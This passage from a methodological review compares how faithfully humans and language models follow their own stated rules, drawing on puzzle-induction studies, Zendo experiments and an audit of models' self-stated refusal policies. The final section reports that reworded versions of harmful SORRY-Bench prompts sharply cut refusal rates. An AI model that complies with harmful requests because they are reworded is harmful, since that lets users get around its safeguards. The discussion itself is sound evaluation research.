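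Evidence from economics points to a different problem for short rules. In *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026) had three language models code messages that participants sent one another in three experiments. The models' combined coding agreed with research assistants' coding at an average kappa of 0.750. The assistants' coding agreed with the original coding of the same messages at only 0.682, although the original studies used different methods.

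The models did well by that measure, but they made systematic errors with the shorthand that groups of participants often invent for things they discuss repeatedly. The assistants had little trouble with this shorthand, while the models needed Baranski and colleagues to explain the terms in the prompt. A terse rule such as "same but flipped" could cause similar trouble, because it relies on the reader having seen the puzzle.

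The average also hides large errors. Across all categories, the models applied a label 17.6% of the time and the assistants 16.9%. In one category from a coordination game, the models labeled 45% of messages and the assistants 19%. A judge that is accurate on average could still misread one kind of rule. If that kind of rule came mostly from people, the error would look like a difference between people and models.

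Agreement with human coders doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Baranski and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary human coder who is right 90% of the time and a model that matches the coder 82% of the time. If the model only imitates the coder, it is right 75.6% of the time. A judge that imitates coders who are generous to loose rules will be generous to them too.

A good codebook can help. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) prompted models with nearly the same instructions that researchers had written for human annotators in three economic studies. The models' labels matched the human ones 82% to 88% of the time across the three tasks. Larger models made better use of the detailed instructions, while extra detail could make smaller models worse. Asking the models to reason first did not reliably help.

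However, Çelebi and Penczynski scored the models only on messages that two human annotators had labelled the same way. This excluded ambiguous messages, so the 82% to 88% is probably too optimistic for a set of rules that includes many vague ones. Baranski and colleagues found that models tended to disagree with assistants on the same messages that the assistants disagreed about among themselves. If people's rules are vaguer than models' rules, a judge will probably make more mistakes on people's rules.

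A researcher could test a judge by writing a short and a long version of the same rule and checking whether both get the same category. "Remove the top and bottom shapes" should get the same category with or without "and leave the middle ones alone". The test should also include incorrect rules, because a judge that is lenient toward long rules would accept more of them in their long versions. Human coders should take the same test, since length may influence them too.

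### Hiding who wrote the rule

A coder who knows that a rule came from a model may look harder for a shortcut. Beger and colleagues do not mention hiding the source of the rules from their coders. Andersson and Wang hid the source by labelling the two explanations in each pair "A" and "B" and not disclosing which model or prompt produced each.

Removing the label is a sensible first step, but a rule's wording can still reveal whether a person or a model wrote it. Some human rules begin with an instruction to press the Copy button in the participants' drawing tool, and some model rules describe replacing cells with zeros. Length would also be a clue if one group usually wrote longer rules.

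An editor who does not code the rules could delete references to the drawing tool, replace colour numbers with names and rewrite all the rules in a similar style. The editor would have to keep every clause and add none, since expanding a short rule or trimming a long one could change its category. After coding, each coder could guess whether a human or a model wrote each rule, and guesses no better than chance would suggest that the blinding had worked.

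Some clues to whether a person or a model wrote a rule are part of the rule itself. In one puzzle, o3's shortcut was to find the colour with the largest number and extend it upwards. People never saw those numbers, so any coder who reads this rule will know that a model wrote it, and editing out the number would also remove the shortcut. Complete blinding would require people and models to see the puzzles in the same form.

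## List and grid puzzles: what human rules leave out and model rules add

*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) shows where some of the differences in wording between human and model rules come from. In the study, GPT-4 and crowdworkers wrote rules for 50 puzzles from each of two collections. In List Functions, a hidden rule turns one list of numbers into another, and in MiniARC, it changes a small grid of coloured cells. The study used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so newer models may write and apply rules differently.

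Three crowdworkers wrote a rule for each puzzle. Three others then compared each human rule with GPT-4's and judged which was clearer and which fitted the examples better. For the lists, they rated 78.9% of the human rules and 74.9% of GPT-4's as at least as clear as the other rule in the pair. For the grids, the human rules did much better on both clarity and fit, and Qiu and colleagues describe GPT-4's as verbose and hard to interpret. The clarity ratings are weak evidence because the judges agreed little on clarity, with an average kappa of 0.13, compared with 0.53 on fit.

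### What GPT-4 added

One grid puzzle works like Tetris. One person's 15-word rule was to "drop the object", delete any row this fills and drop whatever remains. GPT-4's 58-word rule turns every 4 (yellow) into 0 (black), keeps any 1 (blue) that has 0s on both sides or is in the last row, and turns everything else into 0. The instruction about 4s is an inert clause because the final instruction already covers them. The rule also never moves anything, so the extra detail doesn't make it a better description of a falling object.

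In one list puzzle, each number appears one fewer time in the output than in the input. GPT-4's rule was to remove the last occurrence of each number, but to "keep all instances except the last" if a number appears more than twice. The second instruction repeats the first, although it is worded as an exception. A coder who counts clauses would find two, even though any output that violates the second also violates the first.

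The length of GPT-4's rules also depended on the prompt. Qiu and colleagues tried a second MiniARC prompt that explained the colours and listed likely changes, such as reflection. For one puzzle, GPT-4 responded with a 26-word rule about mirroring the grid along its diagonal, compared with a 68-word procedure under the original prompt. Only some rules became more readable, and accuracy on unseen grids hardly changed (17.8%, compared with 18.7% under the original prompt).

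### What people left to the reader

"Drop the object" doesn't specify which object to drop, how far it falls or what colour it ends up. Someone who knows Tetris can work out most of this, so the writer can leave it out. Other people in the study mentioned staircases or filling in boxes, and some asked questions, such as which colour is more common in a row.

A literal coder misses whatever the writer expected the reader to infer. For the list puzzle, one person wrote, "If a number is repeated n times then output only n-1 times". Strictly speaking, a number that appears four times is repeated three times, so a literal coder would expect two copies in the output. The examples make clear that the writer meant three copies.

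The same rule doesn't give an order, so it leaves undecided whether the list 1, 2, 2, 1 should become 1, 2 or 2, 1. GPT-4's rule gives 1, 2, while another person's rule, to keep only numbers that duplicate an earlier one, gives 2, 1. Both exact rules fit the examples that Qiu and colleagues print, but at least one must be wrong about this list, whereas the looser rule can't be. A generous coder who knows the puzzle might also fill in the right order and credit the writer with it.

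*How Humans Communicate Programming Tasks in Natural Language* (Pickering, Williams and colleagues, 2025) measured how much readers can recover from other people's descriptions. Writers received wordy accounts of small tasks, such as counting the even numbers in a list, and rewrote each one more simply for another person. The writers answered 66% of the test questions correctly and the readers 52%. Given the same descriptions, GPT-4 got 59.8% right when it answered directly and 45.6% when it wrote a program to produce the answers.

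The program's disadvantage came from incomplete descriptions. Pickering and colleagues judged that 45 of 100 sampled descriptions contained everything a reader needed. For these, GPT-4 averaged 3.24 correct answers out of 4 when answering directly and 3.47 with a program. Another 33 contained none of the necessary information, yet GPT-4 averaged 1.85 when answering directly and 1.27 with a program. One likely reason is that a program's interpretation is fixed in advance, while GPT-4 can use hints in the question when answering directly. Guessing would also have helped, because several tasks had only two possible answers.

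This pattern did not hold in a second experiment with harder tasks. Even when the descriptions were complete, GPT-4 averaged 1.6 out of 4 when it answered directly and 0.7 when it wrote a program. The loss that seems to come from literal coding may therefore be partly due to the difficulty of writing the program.

These people were describing tasks that researchers had set, not the rules behind their own decisions, but anyone coding human rules faces similar gaps. In the first experiment, the option to ask the writer questions did not significantly improve readers' scores. Questions about particular inputs and answers worked best, and those exchanges were useful 61.5% of the time. A coder with a card that the rule leaves undecided should probably ask the writer about that card rather than ask for a clearer rule.

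### Rules that grow by exceptions

In the main procedure, GPT-4 proposed five rules, a program tested them on the examples, and GPT-4 then saw which examples the best rule had failed and could revise its rules. This could go on for up to three rounds. Qiu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to add an exception for a failed example instead of looking for a new idea. In one case, it changed a rule to remove the number 2 into a rule to remove 6 if present and otherwise remove 2.

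Qiu and colleagues describe no such rounds of revision for the crowdworkers, so some of the extra length of the model's rules may come from the procedure. But when GPT-4 proposed one rule per round, using three rounds instead of one raised accuracy on unseen examples from 51.6% to 61.7% for lists and from 5.9% to 10.1% for grids.

Listing exceptions can improve a faithfulness score, as in the example of the 16 cards. A reporter who sorts by "red, round, large and plain-bordered" but says only "red" has seven violations. If the reporter could see those seven cards and list them as exceptions, the report would have no violations. The new rule would have eight clauses but would give the same verdicts as the original four-clause rule.

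A reporter who had seen only four of the seven cards could list four exceptions and score perfectly on the cards seen so far, but the other three would still be violations. A study that allows revision should therefore give people and models the same chance to revise, then score both on new items.

### Proposing a rule and applying it

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could apply its own rules. They gave it a rule and a new input, without the original examples, and compared its answers with those of a program that applied the same rule. They did this for lists, grids and two other sets of puzzles, ACRE (working out which objects switch on a light) and MiniSCAN (translating made-up words into sequences of colours).

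| Puzzles | GPT-4 answers without a rule | Program applies GPT-4's rule | GPT-4 applies its own rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 64.0% | 82.5% | 77.8% |
| MiniSCAN | 61.7% | 93.3% | 67.6% |
| List Functions | 65.1% | 71.2% | 65.8% |
| MiniARC | 33.1% | 18.7% | 10.8% |

The figures give accuracy on unseen examples. Accuracy fell on all four sets when GPT-4, rather than the program, applied the rules, but long rules can explain only part of this. On MiniARC, where the rules were wordy, GPT-4's accuracy was about two-fifths lower than the program's. However, the largest fall in percentage points was on MiniSCAN, where GPT-4 was instructed to make its rules as minimal as possible. A short MiniSCAN rule can apply several times within one answer, so the number of steps may matter more than the number of words. Qiu and colleagues did not report results by rule length.

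On MiniSCAN, the program got all ten unseen examples right in 85 of 100 puzzles, while GPT-4 never did. Independent mistakes could explain GPT-4's result, because a solver with a 67.6% chance of getting each example right would get all ten right only 2% of the time. The same result could occur if GPT-4 always got a few kinds of example wrong.

On MiniARC, GPT-4 got more grids right by answering directly than the program did by applying GPT-4's rule. The gap was 14.4 percentage points, so the rule and the direct answer must have disagreed on at least 14.4% of the grids. Errors in turning the rules into code probably don't explain this, since rules that GPT-4 wrote directly as code did about equally well, at 18.1%. But GPT-4 was trying to state the puzzle's rule, not describe its own decisions, so these disagreements are not failed self-reports.

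Qiu and colleagues did not run an equivalent test on the human rules. They suggest that people can intuitively use a rule once they have found it, but the crowdworkers only wrote and compared rules. The study is good evidence that GPT-4 misapplied its own rules, but it doesn't show that people would have applied theirs any better.

Running a rule as code can also make it look better than it is. In *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (Parab, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote rules for 100 list functions, turned them into programs and corrected the programs against the examples. When a judging model rated none of the stated rules correct, the final program still solved the test example 37% of the time. In Qiu and colleagues' study, the model that translated the rules into code was not given the examples, so the program's score is a better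 test of the stated rules.

Evidence on later models is mixed. In *IDEA*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the hidden rules of several kinds of puzzle. GPT-4o solved 91% of the puzzles about finding a door code, but only 30% of those about combining strings of letters to make a target string. The rules for combining letters were short, so length was probably not the main obstacle, but the solver had to plan a series of combinations.

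Rules and answers agreed more closely in the ConceptARC and object-category studies, but in those studies the models wrote each rule just before the answer. None of these studies repeats Qiu and colleagues' comparison using a newer model.

### Rules that people keep to themselves

Coders never see some human rules because people don't state them. He et al. also compared models with 50 people on puzzles that the solver investigates by experiment, such as trying a door code and seeing which digits are right. GPT-4o's first rule was correct about 30% of the time, compared with about 10% for people. According to He et al., people generally held back from stating a rule when they were unsure, while models stated one anyway.

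This difference arose partly because the software made the models state a rule before they could run any experiments. People held back early but still did well later, solving 63% of the puzzles compared with 50% for GPT-4o.

People can look more faithful than they are when they withhold rules they are unsure of. Suppose people and models are each sure of their rule on 60 of 100 puzzles and unsure on 40, and each puzzle involves the same number of decisions. Both groups violate their rule in 5% of decisions when they are sure and 30% when they are unsure. Models that always state a rule have a violation rate of 15%. If people withhold 30 of their 40 unsure rules, their violation rate on the remaining 70 is 8.6%, even though both groups are equally good at stating their rules.

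Counting each missing rule as a failure would have the opposite effect by penalising people for admitting doubt. The bounds used for ConceptARC's unclassified human rules would show how much the missing rules could matter.

A better design would ask people and models for their best guess and a confidence rating, then compare the same share of rules from each group, starting with those rated most confident. In the example, the 70 most confident rules from each group would have a violation rate of 8.6%. This works only if the ratings are informative. If a model rates every rule as certain, the researcher can't use the ratings to choose among them.

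## Object categories and Zendo: translating stated rules into logic

Translating a stated rule into logic or computer code makes it clear whether each item fits the rule. It also separates wordiness from content, because a coder can count the conditions in the logic instead of the words in the sentence. But a vague rule has no single correct translation, so the coder has to decide what the unclear parts mean.

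### What the translation of GPT-4's rules measured

In the object-category study, GPT-4 stated 850 rules for the 34 simpler hidden rules and 1,950 for the 78 harder ones. The simpler hidden rules need only propositional logic ("and", "or" and "not"). The harder ones need first-order logic, which can also express "every", "some" and relations between objects, such as "same color as another object". GPT-3.5 drafted a Python translation of each stated rule. Loo and colleagues then checked and corrected by hand all 850 propositional translations and the translations for 16 randomly chosen harder hidden rules.

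They could then compare the code with GPT-4's own labels, which gave the faithfulness figures of 96.3% for the simpler rules and 95.5% for the harder ones. Comparing the same code with the correct labels GPT-4 had already seen measured how well each stated rule fitted the evidence, and the average was 90.1% for the simpler rules and 76.6% for the harder ones. GPT-4's rules were also wordier in the harder cases, yet it kept to them almost as closely. This is some evidence that long rules don't always produce more violations, though GPT-4 had the advantage of writing each rule just before it labelled the objects.

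Loo and colleagues also used the code to check whether GPT-4's final rule was equivalent to the hidden one. They counted it as equivalent if it gave the correct label to every object shown so far. This test is slightly lenient, because a rule could pass it and still differ from the hidden rule on a kind of object that never appeared. Three sizes, three colours and three shapes make 27 kinds of object, and about 72 randomly chosen objects will miss one or two kinds on average. The true figure for the simpler rules may therefore be a little below the reported 44.1%.

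Loo and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a Bayesian model, which weighs many candidate rules by their simplicity and fit to the evidence. The Bayesian model's rules were usually shorter. For one hidden rule, GPT-4 wrote "blue or (green and not circle) or yellow (rectangle or triangle)", while the Bayesian model's most probable rule was "(not circle) or blue". Both rules give the same label to all 27 kinds of object, so a coder could reduce the first to the second without changing any labels.

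Despite its shorter rules, the Bayesian model followed its most probable rule less often than GPT-4 followed its stated one. Its rates were 90.2% for the simpler hidden rules and 89.6% for the sample of harder ones. Loo and colleagues attribute the mismatches to a noise setting, fitted to people's answers, that lets the model depart from its rules. Another likely cause is that the model's labels combine all its candidate rules, so the others can together outweigh the most probable one. Similarly, people who are torn between several rules may honestly give the most likely one when asked for a single rule, and still make some decisions that contradict it.

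### Why GPT-4 had no human reports to match

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) ran the original task with an average of 22 people per list of objects. The labels allow a comparison of accuracy, but the researchers did not analyse people's vague descriptions of the rules, so there is no human figure to compare with GPT-4's 96.3%.

Piantadosi and colleagues suggested that people may not hold these rules in a form they can put into words. If so, the short descriptions leave out conditions that people use, as when the card sorter applies four clauses but says only "red". Loo and colleagues think that different questions or higher pay might still produce usable descriptions. If they are right, the short descriptions partly reflect how the researchers asked.

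Loo and colleagues also raise the possibility that people's unspoken rules resemble GPT-4's long ones, with features added to cover each new example. Comparing accuracy can't settle this, because rules of very different lengths could produce similar scores. On the last quarter of objects for the simpler rules, people labelled 93.2% correctly, and GPT-4 labelled 93.4% correctly when it also had to state its rule.

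Asking people for rules might change their decisions, as it seems to have done for GPT-4. On the harder rules, GPT-4's accuracy on the last quarter of objects was 73.7% when it wasn't asked for rules and 68.7% when it was, compared with 79.2% for people. A fair study would ask people and models for their rules at the same points in the task.

It would also need new data from a model. When Loo and colleagues retested the same version of GPT-4 in March 2025, they could not reproduce its earlier performance, probably because of undisclosed changes to the model.

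### Counting conditions instead of words

Zendo is a tabletop game in which players build small scenes out of coloured pieces to discover a hidden rule about which scenes qualify. In *Grounding Compositional Hypothesis Generation in Specific Instances*, Bramley, Rothe and colleagues made a computer version with triangular "cones" and wrote ten hidden rules both in words and in logic. Five of them show that a rule's word count is a poor guide to its number of conditions.

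| Rule in words | Words | Conditions in the logic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is upright | 3 | 1 |
| There is exactly 1 blue | 5 | 1 |
| All are blue or small | 5 | 2 |
| A blue touches a red | 5 | 3 |
| Some pieces are stacked | 4 | 6 |

In the logic, "stacked" means that both cones are upright, one is on the ground, the other is off it, they have the same horizontal position, and they touch. A person who says "stacked" and a model that spells out all these conditions may be stating the same rule. Translating both into logic would remove this difference in wording.

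The number of conditions in a translated rule depends on the vocabulary of the logic. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) adapted Zendo for language models by describing each scene in text, including which blocks each block stacks. With that vocabulary, "stacked" is a single condition. Comparisons of the complexity of human and model rules should therefore use one vocabulary for both.

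A translation can also add conditions that the speaker never intended. In ordinary English, a cone lying on its side on top of another is stacked, but the logical version of the rule requires both to be upright. If a participant gave the rule as "some are stacked" and chose a scene with a cone lying on another, a coder who used the logical version would record a violation, although the participant had followed the rule as most people would understand it.

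### Two translations of one vague rule

Suppose a Zendo player gives the rule as "the red ones are upright". One reasonable translation is that every red piece in the scene is upright:

∀x (red(x) → upright(x)).

Another is that the scene contains at least one upright red piece:

∃x (red(x) ∧ upright(x)).

The symbols ∀ and ∃ mean "for every" and "there is at least one". By the usual convention in logic, a rule about every red piece is true of a scene with no red pieces, because no red piece breaks it, while a rule that requires at least one red piece is false of that scene.

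Suppose the player then judges eight scenes.

| Red pieces in the scene | Number of scenes | Player's decision | "Every red piece is upright" | "At least one red piece is upright" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All upright | 2 | in | in | in |
| One upright, one lying down | 1 | in | out | in |
| One upright, two lying down | 1 | out | out | in |
| All lying down | 2 | out | out | out |
| None | 2 | out | in | out |

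The player commits three violations under the "every" translation and one under the "at least one" translation. If a model states an exact rule and violates it on two of the eight scenes, the coder's choice of translation determines whether the player or the model looks more faithful.

When a coder can list the plausible translations of a rule, scoring every scene under each translation gives tighter bounds on the number of violations than treating each disputed scene as a separate unknown. Here the translations disagree on four scenes, and the player has no violations on the other four. Treating the disputed scenes separately gives a range of zero to four violations, but using the same translation for every scene narrows the range to between one and three.

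Vague rules would gain an unfair advantage if the coder chose whichever translation best fit the player's decisions. A player who tossed a coin for every scene would average four violations under either translation, but only 3.25 if the coder kept the better-fitting one. An exact rule has only one translation, so a coin-tossing player who stated one would still average four. The coder should therefore choose a translation before seeing the decisions, or report the result for every plausible translation.

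Code can hide this problem because it normally returns "true" or "false" for every item, even when the rule's original wording doesn't settle which is right. A researcher could let the code return "undecided" as well. For rules joined by "and", the verdict would be "out" if any clause clearly failed, and otherwise "undecided" if any clause was unclear. This would record how often the coder had to fill a gap in people's rules and in models' rules.

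### What players wrote and what they predicted

In Bramley and colleagues' experiment, 30 adults tried to discover each of ten rules. For each rule, they saw one scene that followed it, built and tested seven more, predicted which of eight new scenes would follow it, and then wrote down their best guess at the rule. If everyone answered everything, this would give 300 written guesses and 2,400 predictions, enough for a useful test of faithfulness. Bramley and colleagues did not analyse the guesses.

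The participants wrote their guesses after making their predictions, so they could have adjusted a guess to fit them. GPT-4 stated its rule first, which can also increase agreement between the rule and the predictions, but not necessarily by the same amount.

*Active inductive inference in children and adults* (2023) compared 54 children, aged about nine on average, with 50 adults. The children tested more elaborate scenes and made substantially more complex guesses about the hidden rules. The paper attributes this to children constructing ideas in a less finely tuned way, which gives them a wider range of ideas but makes them less reliable at finding simple explanations.

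This result makes it risky to treat "human rules" as if they all had the same form. A model's rules might be longer than adults' but shorter than children's. The result also suggests that a complex rule can reflect what the reporter thinks, in which case a length penalty would penalise an honest answer.

Complexity alone doesn't show whether the children's guesses fitted their decisions. To compare the age groups, a researcher would have to check each guess against the same person's predictions and report how many guesses in each group were too unclear to translate.

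In *Algorithms of adaptation in inductive inference* (2022), participants made predictions and guessed a rule, then revised both after seeing more evidence. Their revised guesses stayed anchored to idiosyncratic parts of the earlier ones. So people, like GPT-4 when it patched its rules with exceptions, may include a clause they would not have written if they had started fresh. A study that allows revisions should compare each set of predictions with the guess from the same stage. Otherwise, participants who changed their minds will seem to have described their rules badly.

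In *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), people and AI agents played the same six games. On each turn, players build a scene and predict whether it follows the rule. If the prediction is correct, they may guess the rule. For both people and agents, the paper measures correctness by the number of games solved and speed by the average number of turns in solved games.

Rule guesses from Zendo games would be difficult to score for faithfulness. Players can state a rule only after a correct prediction, so the record would lack guesses from the turns when they were most likely to be confused. They also build their own scenes, so one player may choose easy cases while another tests the boundaries of the rule. A better test would show every player the same scenes after the game and ask for predictions and a rule, whether or not the player had solved the game.

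### Strict rules and graded rules

Translation into ordinary logic assumes that a rule either fits an item or doesn't. People may instead hold graded rules, which make a decision more likely without guaranteeing it. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* gives the example of "birds lay eggs", which people accept although only about half of birds do.

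The study tested this idea by building a program to play Bramley and colleagues' version of Zendo. GPT-4 Turbo proposed rules in English, GPT-3.5 translated them into code, and the program revised its rules and their weights after each experiment. In one version, every rule was strict. In the other, a rule could be wrong at some rate:

probability of "in" = δ if the scene fits the rule, and 1 − ε if it does not.

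If δ and ε are both 1, the rule is strict. Lower values allow some scenes that fit the rule to be excluded and some that don't fit it to be included.

People predicted an average of 5.26 of the eight scenes correctly. The graded version of the program scored 5.35 and the strict version 6.55, so the strict version was more accurate but less like people. The graded version also explained 57% of the variation in people's accuracy across the ten rules, compared with 10% for the strict version. Accuracy was scored separately for scenes that followed the rule and scenes that did not.

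The study also scored each version by the log-likelihood it gave to people's individual predictions, where higher is better. Random guessing on 2,400 predictions would score about −1,664. The graded version did only modestly better at −1,479, equivalent to a typical probability of about 54% for each human answer. The strict version scored −5,210, far worse than guessing.

That last comparison is weaker evidence for graded rules than it seems, because a strict rule makes any contrary answer almost impossible, so a few careless answers can sharply lower its score. The formula for a graded rule could equally describe a person who holds a strict rule and sometimes slips. The gap between 57% and 10% is harder to explain by slips, because a constant rate of random slips would reduce accuracy without changing which scenes were easiest. Even so, the program was fitted to patterns in people's predictions,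 and their written guesses might show whether they thought of the rules as strict.

If people hold graded rules, strict coding will make them look less faithful to their rules than they are. Suppose someone sorts the 16 cards, eight red and eight blue, by the rule "mostly the red ones" and, over many rounds, includes 80% of the red cards and 10% of the blue ones. The stated rule describes these decisions well, but a coder who translates it as "red" will record an average of 1.6 violations among the red cards and 0.8 among the blue cards per round. That is a violation rate of 15%, three times the rate of someone who states "red" as a strict rule and slips on 5% of cards.

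Accepting any result that fits the word "mostly" would be too lenient. If "mostly" means that more than half of the red cards go in, someone tossing a coin for each of the eight red cards would satisfy it 36% of the time. The researcher could instead ask what percentage of red cards and of blue cards the reporter would put in, then compare those figures with decisions over many rounds. An answer of 80% and 10% would be precise enough for those decisions to contradict it.

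The researcher should ask models the same question. A model may write "red" as if the rule were exact and still treat it as a tendency. Reading only people's rules as graded would therefore hold people and models to different standards.

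## Refusal policies: absolute rules and rules with conditions

"I always refuse" is a short, strict rule, while "I refuse unless the request is educational" is longer and allows exceptions. In April 2026, Avni Mittal scored GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B and o4-mini on both kinds of rule in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, the audit of self-stated safety policies. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score differently.

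Mittal asked each model five questions about each of 45 categories of harmful request: what it does by default, when it refuses, when it complies, whether the framing of a request matters, and how it would state its policy in one sentence. A judge model then sorted the policies into four types. An absolute policy is to refuse every request in the category. A conditional policy is to refuse by default but comply under stated conditions. An adaptive policy also includes conditions, but under it the framing of a request, such as a fictional setting, can change the response. An opaque policy is too vague to test.

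The models responded to test prompts in separate conversations, which produced 47,496 observations. A category's score is the share of scored prompts on which the model did what its policy predicted, and the overall score is the average across categories.

| Model | Overall | Absolute | Conditional | Adaptive | Opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.800 | 0.777 (20) | 0.784 (9) | 1.000 (3) | (13) |
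| GPT-4.1 | 0.545 | 0.324 (9) | 0.317 (4) | 0.636 (32) | (0) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.294 | 0.264 (34) | 0.119 (4) | 0.543 (7) | (0) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.245 | 0.214 (36) | 0.180 (5) | 0.611 (4) | (0) |

The numbers in brackets show how many policies of each type a model stated. Adaptive policies score best for all four models, whereas we would expect them to score worst if extra clauses only gave models more ways to contradict themselves.

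### Why an absolute rule is easy to break

A single act of compliance refutes an absolute refusal rule, but a rule with conditions can allow the same act. Holton (2010) points out in *The Exception Proves the Rule* that a simple universal rule can have "no exceptions, only counterexamples". A rule that allows exceptions still applies in the cases they don't cover.

Suppose a model receives ten requests in one category, four of them educational. It helps with three of the educational requests and one of the others. All four of these responses violate the rule "I always refuse", but only one violates "I refuse unless the request is educational".

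The educational request that the model refused is harder to score. Under Mittal's formal definition of a conditional policy, the model complies whenever the condition holds, so this refusal would be a second violation. Most people would probably read "unless" as permission to help rather than a promise to help, and would count only one violation.

Now suppose the test contains only the six requests that aren't educational. Both rules then have one violation, because no request meets the condition. A study can measure the advantage of a condition only if some test items meet it.

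Mittal's third question asked for exceptions, and "none" was one of the signs of an absolute policy. Reading "always" literally is therefore fairer here than it would be for someone who was never asked about exceptions, though a coder could still read the word as leaving room for obvious ones.

### The conditions were never put to use

About 80% of the observations come from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests for testing whether models refuse. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 44 topics, ten prompts per topic, and 20 rewordings of each prompt. Mittal used 45 topics, which gives 450 original prompts and 9,000 reworded ones.

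On SORRY-Bench, absolute, conditional and adaptive policies all predict refusal. Mittal's reason is that the prompts lack the educational or professional context that would meet a stated condition. A model's score is therefore the proportion of scored prompts it refused, whichever of the three policies it stated.

The other two benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, include harmless requests that look harmful, so they could have tested the conditions. But Mittal excluded prompts for which a policy gave no clear prediction, and all 14,072 violations came from SORRY-Bench.

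The absence of violations on XSTest is hard to explain unless most of the safe prompts were left out of the scoring. Under Mittal's stated method, a model with an absolute policy commits a violation if it answers one of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. Llama had absolute policies for 36 of the 45 categories, but it refused only 36% of all 450 XSTest prompts, so it must have answered at least 88 of the safe ones.

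In addition, some SORRY-Bench prompts probably don't call for refusal. Mittal describes the prompts as unambiguously harmful, but Xie and colleagues call the topics "potentially unsafe" and say that some developers may be happy for their models to give legal advice. One of GPT-4.1's violations was drafting a lease for someone's house. Its policy ruled this out, but the violation is weak evidence of how the model handles dangerous requests.

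Other prompts may fall outside the policy. GPT-4.1 said it would refuse all requests for "crime instructions (burglary)", and Mittal recorded a violation when the model advised someone who wanted to claim part of a neighbour's yard, which may be dubious but isn't burglary. Similarly, a prompt about catching endangered fish counted against a policy on "animal poisoning".

Human rules raise the same question of scope. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, cite a US survey in which 89% of respondents supported free speech for all, whatever their views, but only 29% thought groups like the Nazis should be allowed on public television. Baron and Leshner point out that these answers may not conflict, because someone can believe in free speech without thinking it includes a right to appear on television.

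### Adaptive policies had an easier test

The violation counts imply that Mittal scored adaptive policies on far fewer prompts than the other types. About 6% of GPT-4.1's 1,879 violations, or 113, came from its 32 adaptive policies. Those policies failed on 36.4% of scored prompts, so Mittal must have scored each one on only about ten. The same calculation gives about 200 prompts for each of GPT-4.1's absolute policies. Across the four models, Mittal scored absolute and conditional policies on roughly 140 to 210 prompts each, most of them reworded.

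The examples in the paper fit this pattern. GPT-4.1's adaptive policy on copyright scored 1.00 because the model refused all ten prompts, while DeepSeek's and Llama's conditional policies scored 0.07 and 0.08 on much larger sets. Mittal takes this as a sign that GPT-4.1's nuanced policy described its behaviour accurately, but the three policies weren't tested under the same conditions.

The reworded prompts matter because all four models refused them less often.

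| Model | Original prompts refused | Adaptive score | Reworded prompts refused | Absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 94% | 1.000 | 75% | 0.777 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67% | 0.636 | 23% | 0.324 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 66% | 0.543 | 14% | 0.264 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56% | 0.611 | 19% | 0.214 |

Each model's adaptive score is fairly close to its refusal rate on the original prompts, and its absolute score is closer to its rate on the reworded ones. The choice of prompts could therefore explain most of the advantage of adaptive policies. Rewording may count as a change of framing. If so, an adaptive policy with a clause about framing would give no clear prediction for the reworded prompts, and they would be excluded. This would remove about 95% of the SORRY-Bench test, including most of the prompts the model was likely to fail.

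This also affects the ranking of models, because 32 of GPT-4.1's 45 policies were adaptive, compared with four of Llama's. GPT-4.1's overall score is more than twice Llama's (0.545 against 0.245). But the refusal rates suggest that GPT-4.1 would have scored about 0.25 and Llama about 0.21 if Mittal had scored every policy on all 210 SORRY-Bench prompts in its category.

The choice of prompts probably explains another of Mittal's findings, that 82% of violations involved absolute policies. By the same calculation, absolute policies accounted for about 79% of the scored prompts, so the violations are spread across policy types roughly as one would expect if the type made no difference.

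### What a difference between types can mean

Absolute and conditional policies were tested on similar sets of prompts, so their scores are easier to compare. But each model's absolute policies covered different categories from its conditional ones. A gap between the two scores means that the model refused more often in one group of categories than in the other, which may have nothing to do with whether the rule was absolute or conditional.

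Only DeepSeek has a statistically significant gap, and its absolute policies scored higher (0.264 against 0.119). One would expect the opposite if conditions excused compliance. However, DeepSeek had only four conditional policies, including one on copyright, where it rarely refused. To isolate the effect of the rule's form, a researcher would need to test absolute and conditional rules for the same category on the same prompts.

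The scores also depend on how the judge classified the policies. Under GPT-4.1's stated policy on surveillance, a professional context could change the model's response. By Mittal's definitions, this is a sign of a conditional policy, but the judge labelled the policy adaptive. That label alone could have reduced the test from about 200 prompts to about ten.

The judge was DeepSeek-V3.1, which Mittal describes as external although it is one of the four models tested. Labels from a second judge, GPT-4o, matched 86.7% of DeepSeek-V3.1's, and Mittal found no sign that either judge favoured itself. Most disagreements were about o4-mini, where GPT-4o relabelled 13 of the 20 absolute policies as opaque.

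Opaque policies don't count towards a model's score. o4-mini declined to describe its policy for 13 categories (29%), with replies such as "I'm sorry, but I can't share that." The same kind of bounds as for unclassified human rules in ConceptARC would put its overall score anywhere from 0.57 to 0.86, still above GPT-4.1's 0.545. But if GPT-4o was right that the other 13 policies were opaque too, and the remaining policies still averaged 0.8, the lower bound would fall to about 0.34.

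Even a high score would not show that a model knew its own policy. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations. When the models saw the exact test items, the average correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.24, compared with 0.28 when they answered the same question about "capable AI agents in general". A stated policy should therefore count as self-knowledge only if it predicts the model's behaviour better than a generic policy does. No scoreable policy could meet that standard on SORRY-Bench, because the generic policy "AI models refuse harmful requests" makes the same predictions.

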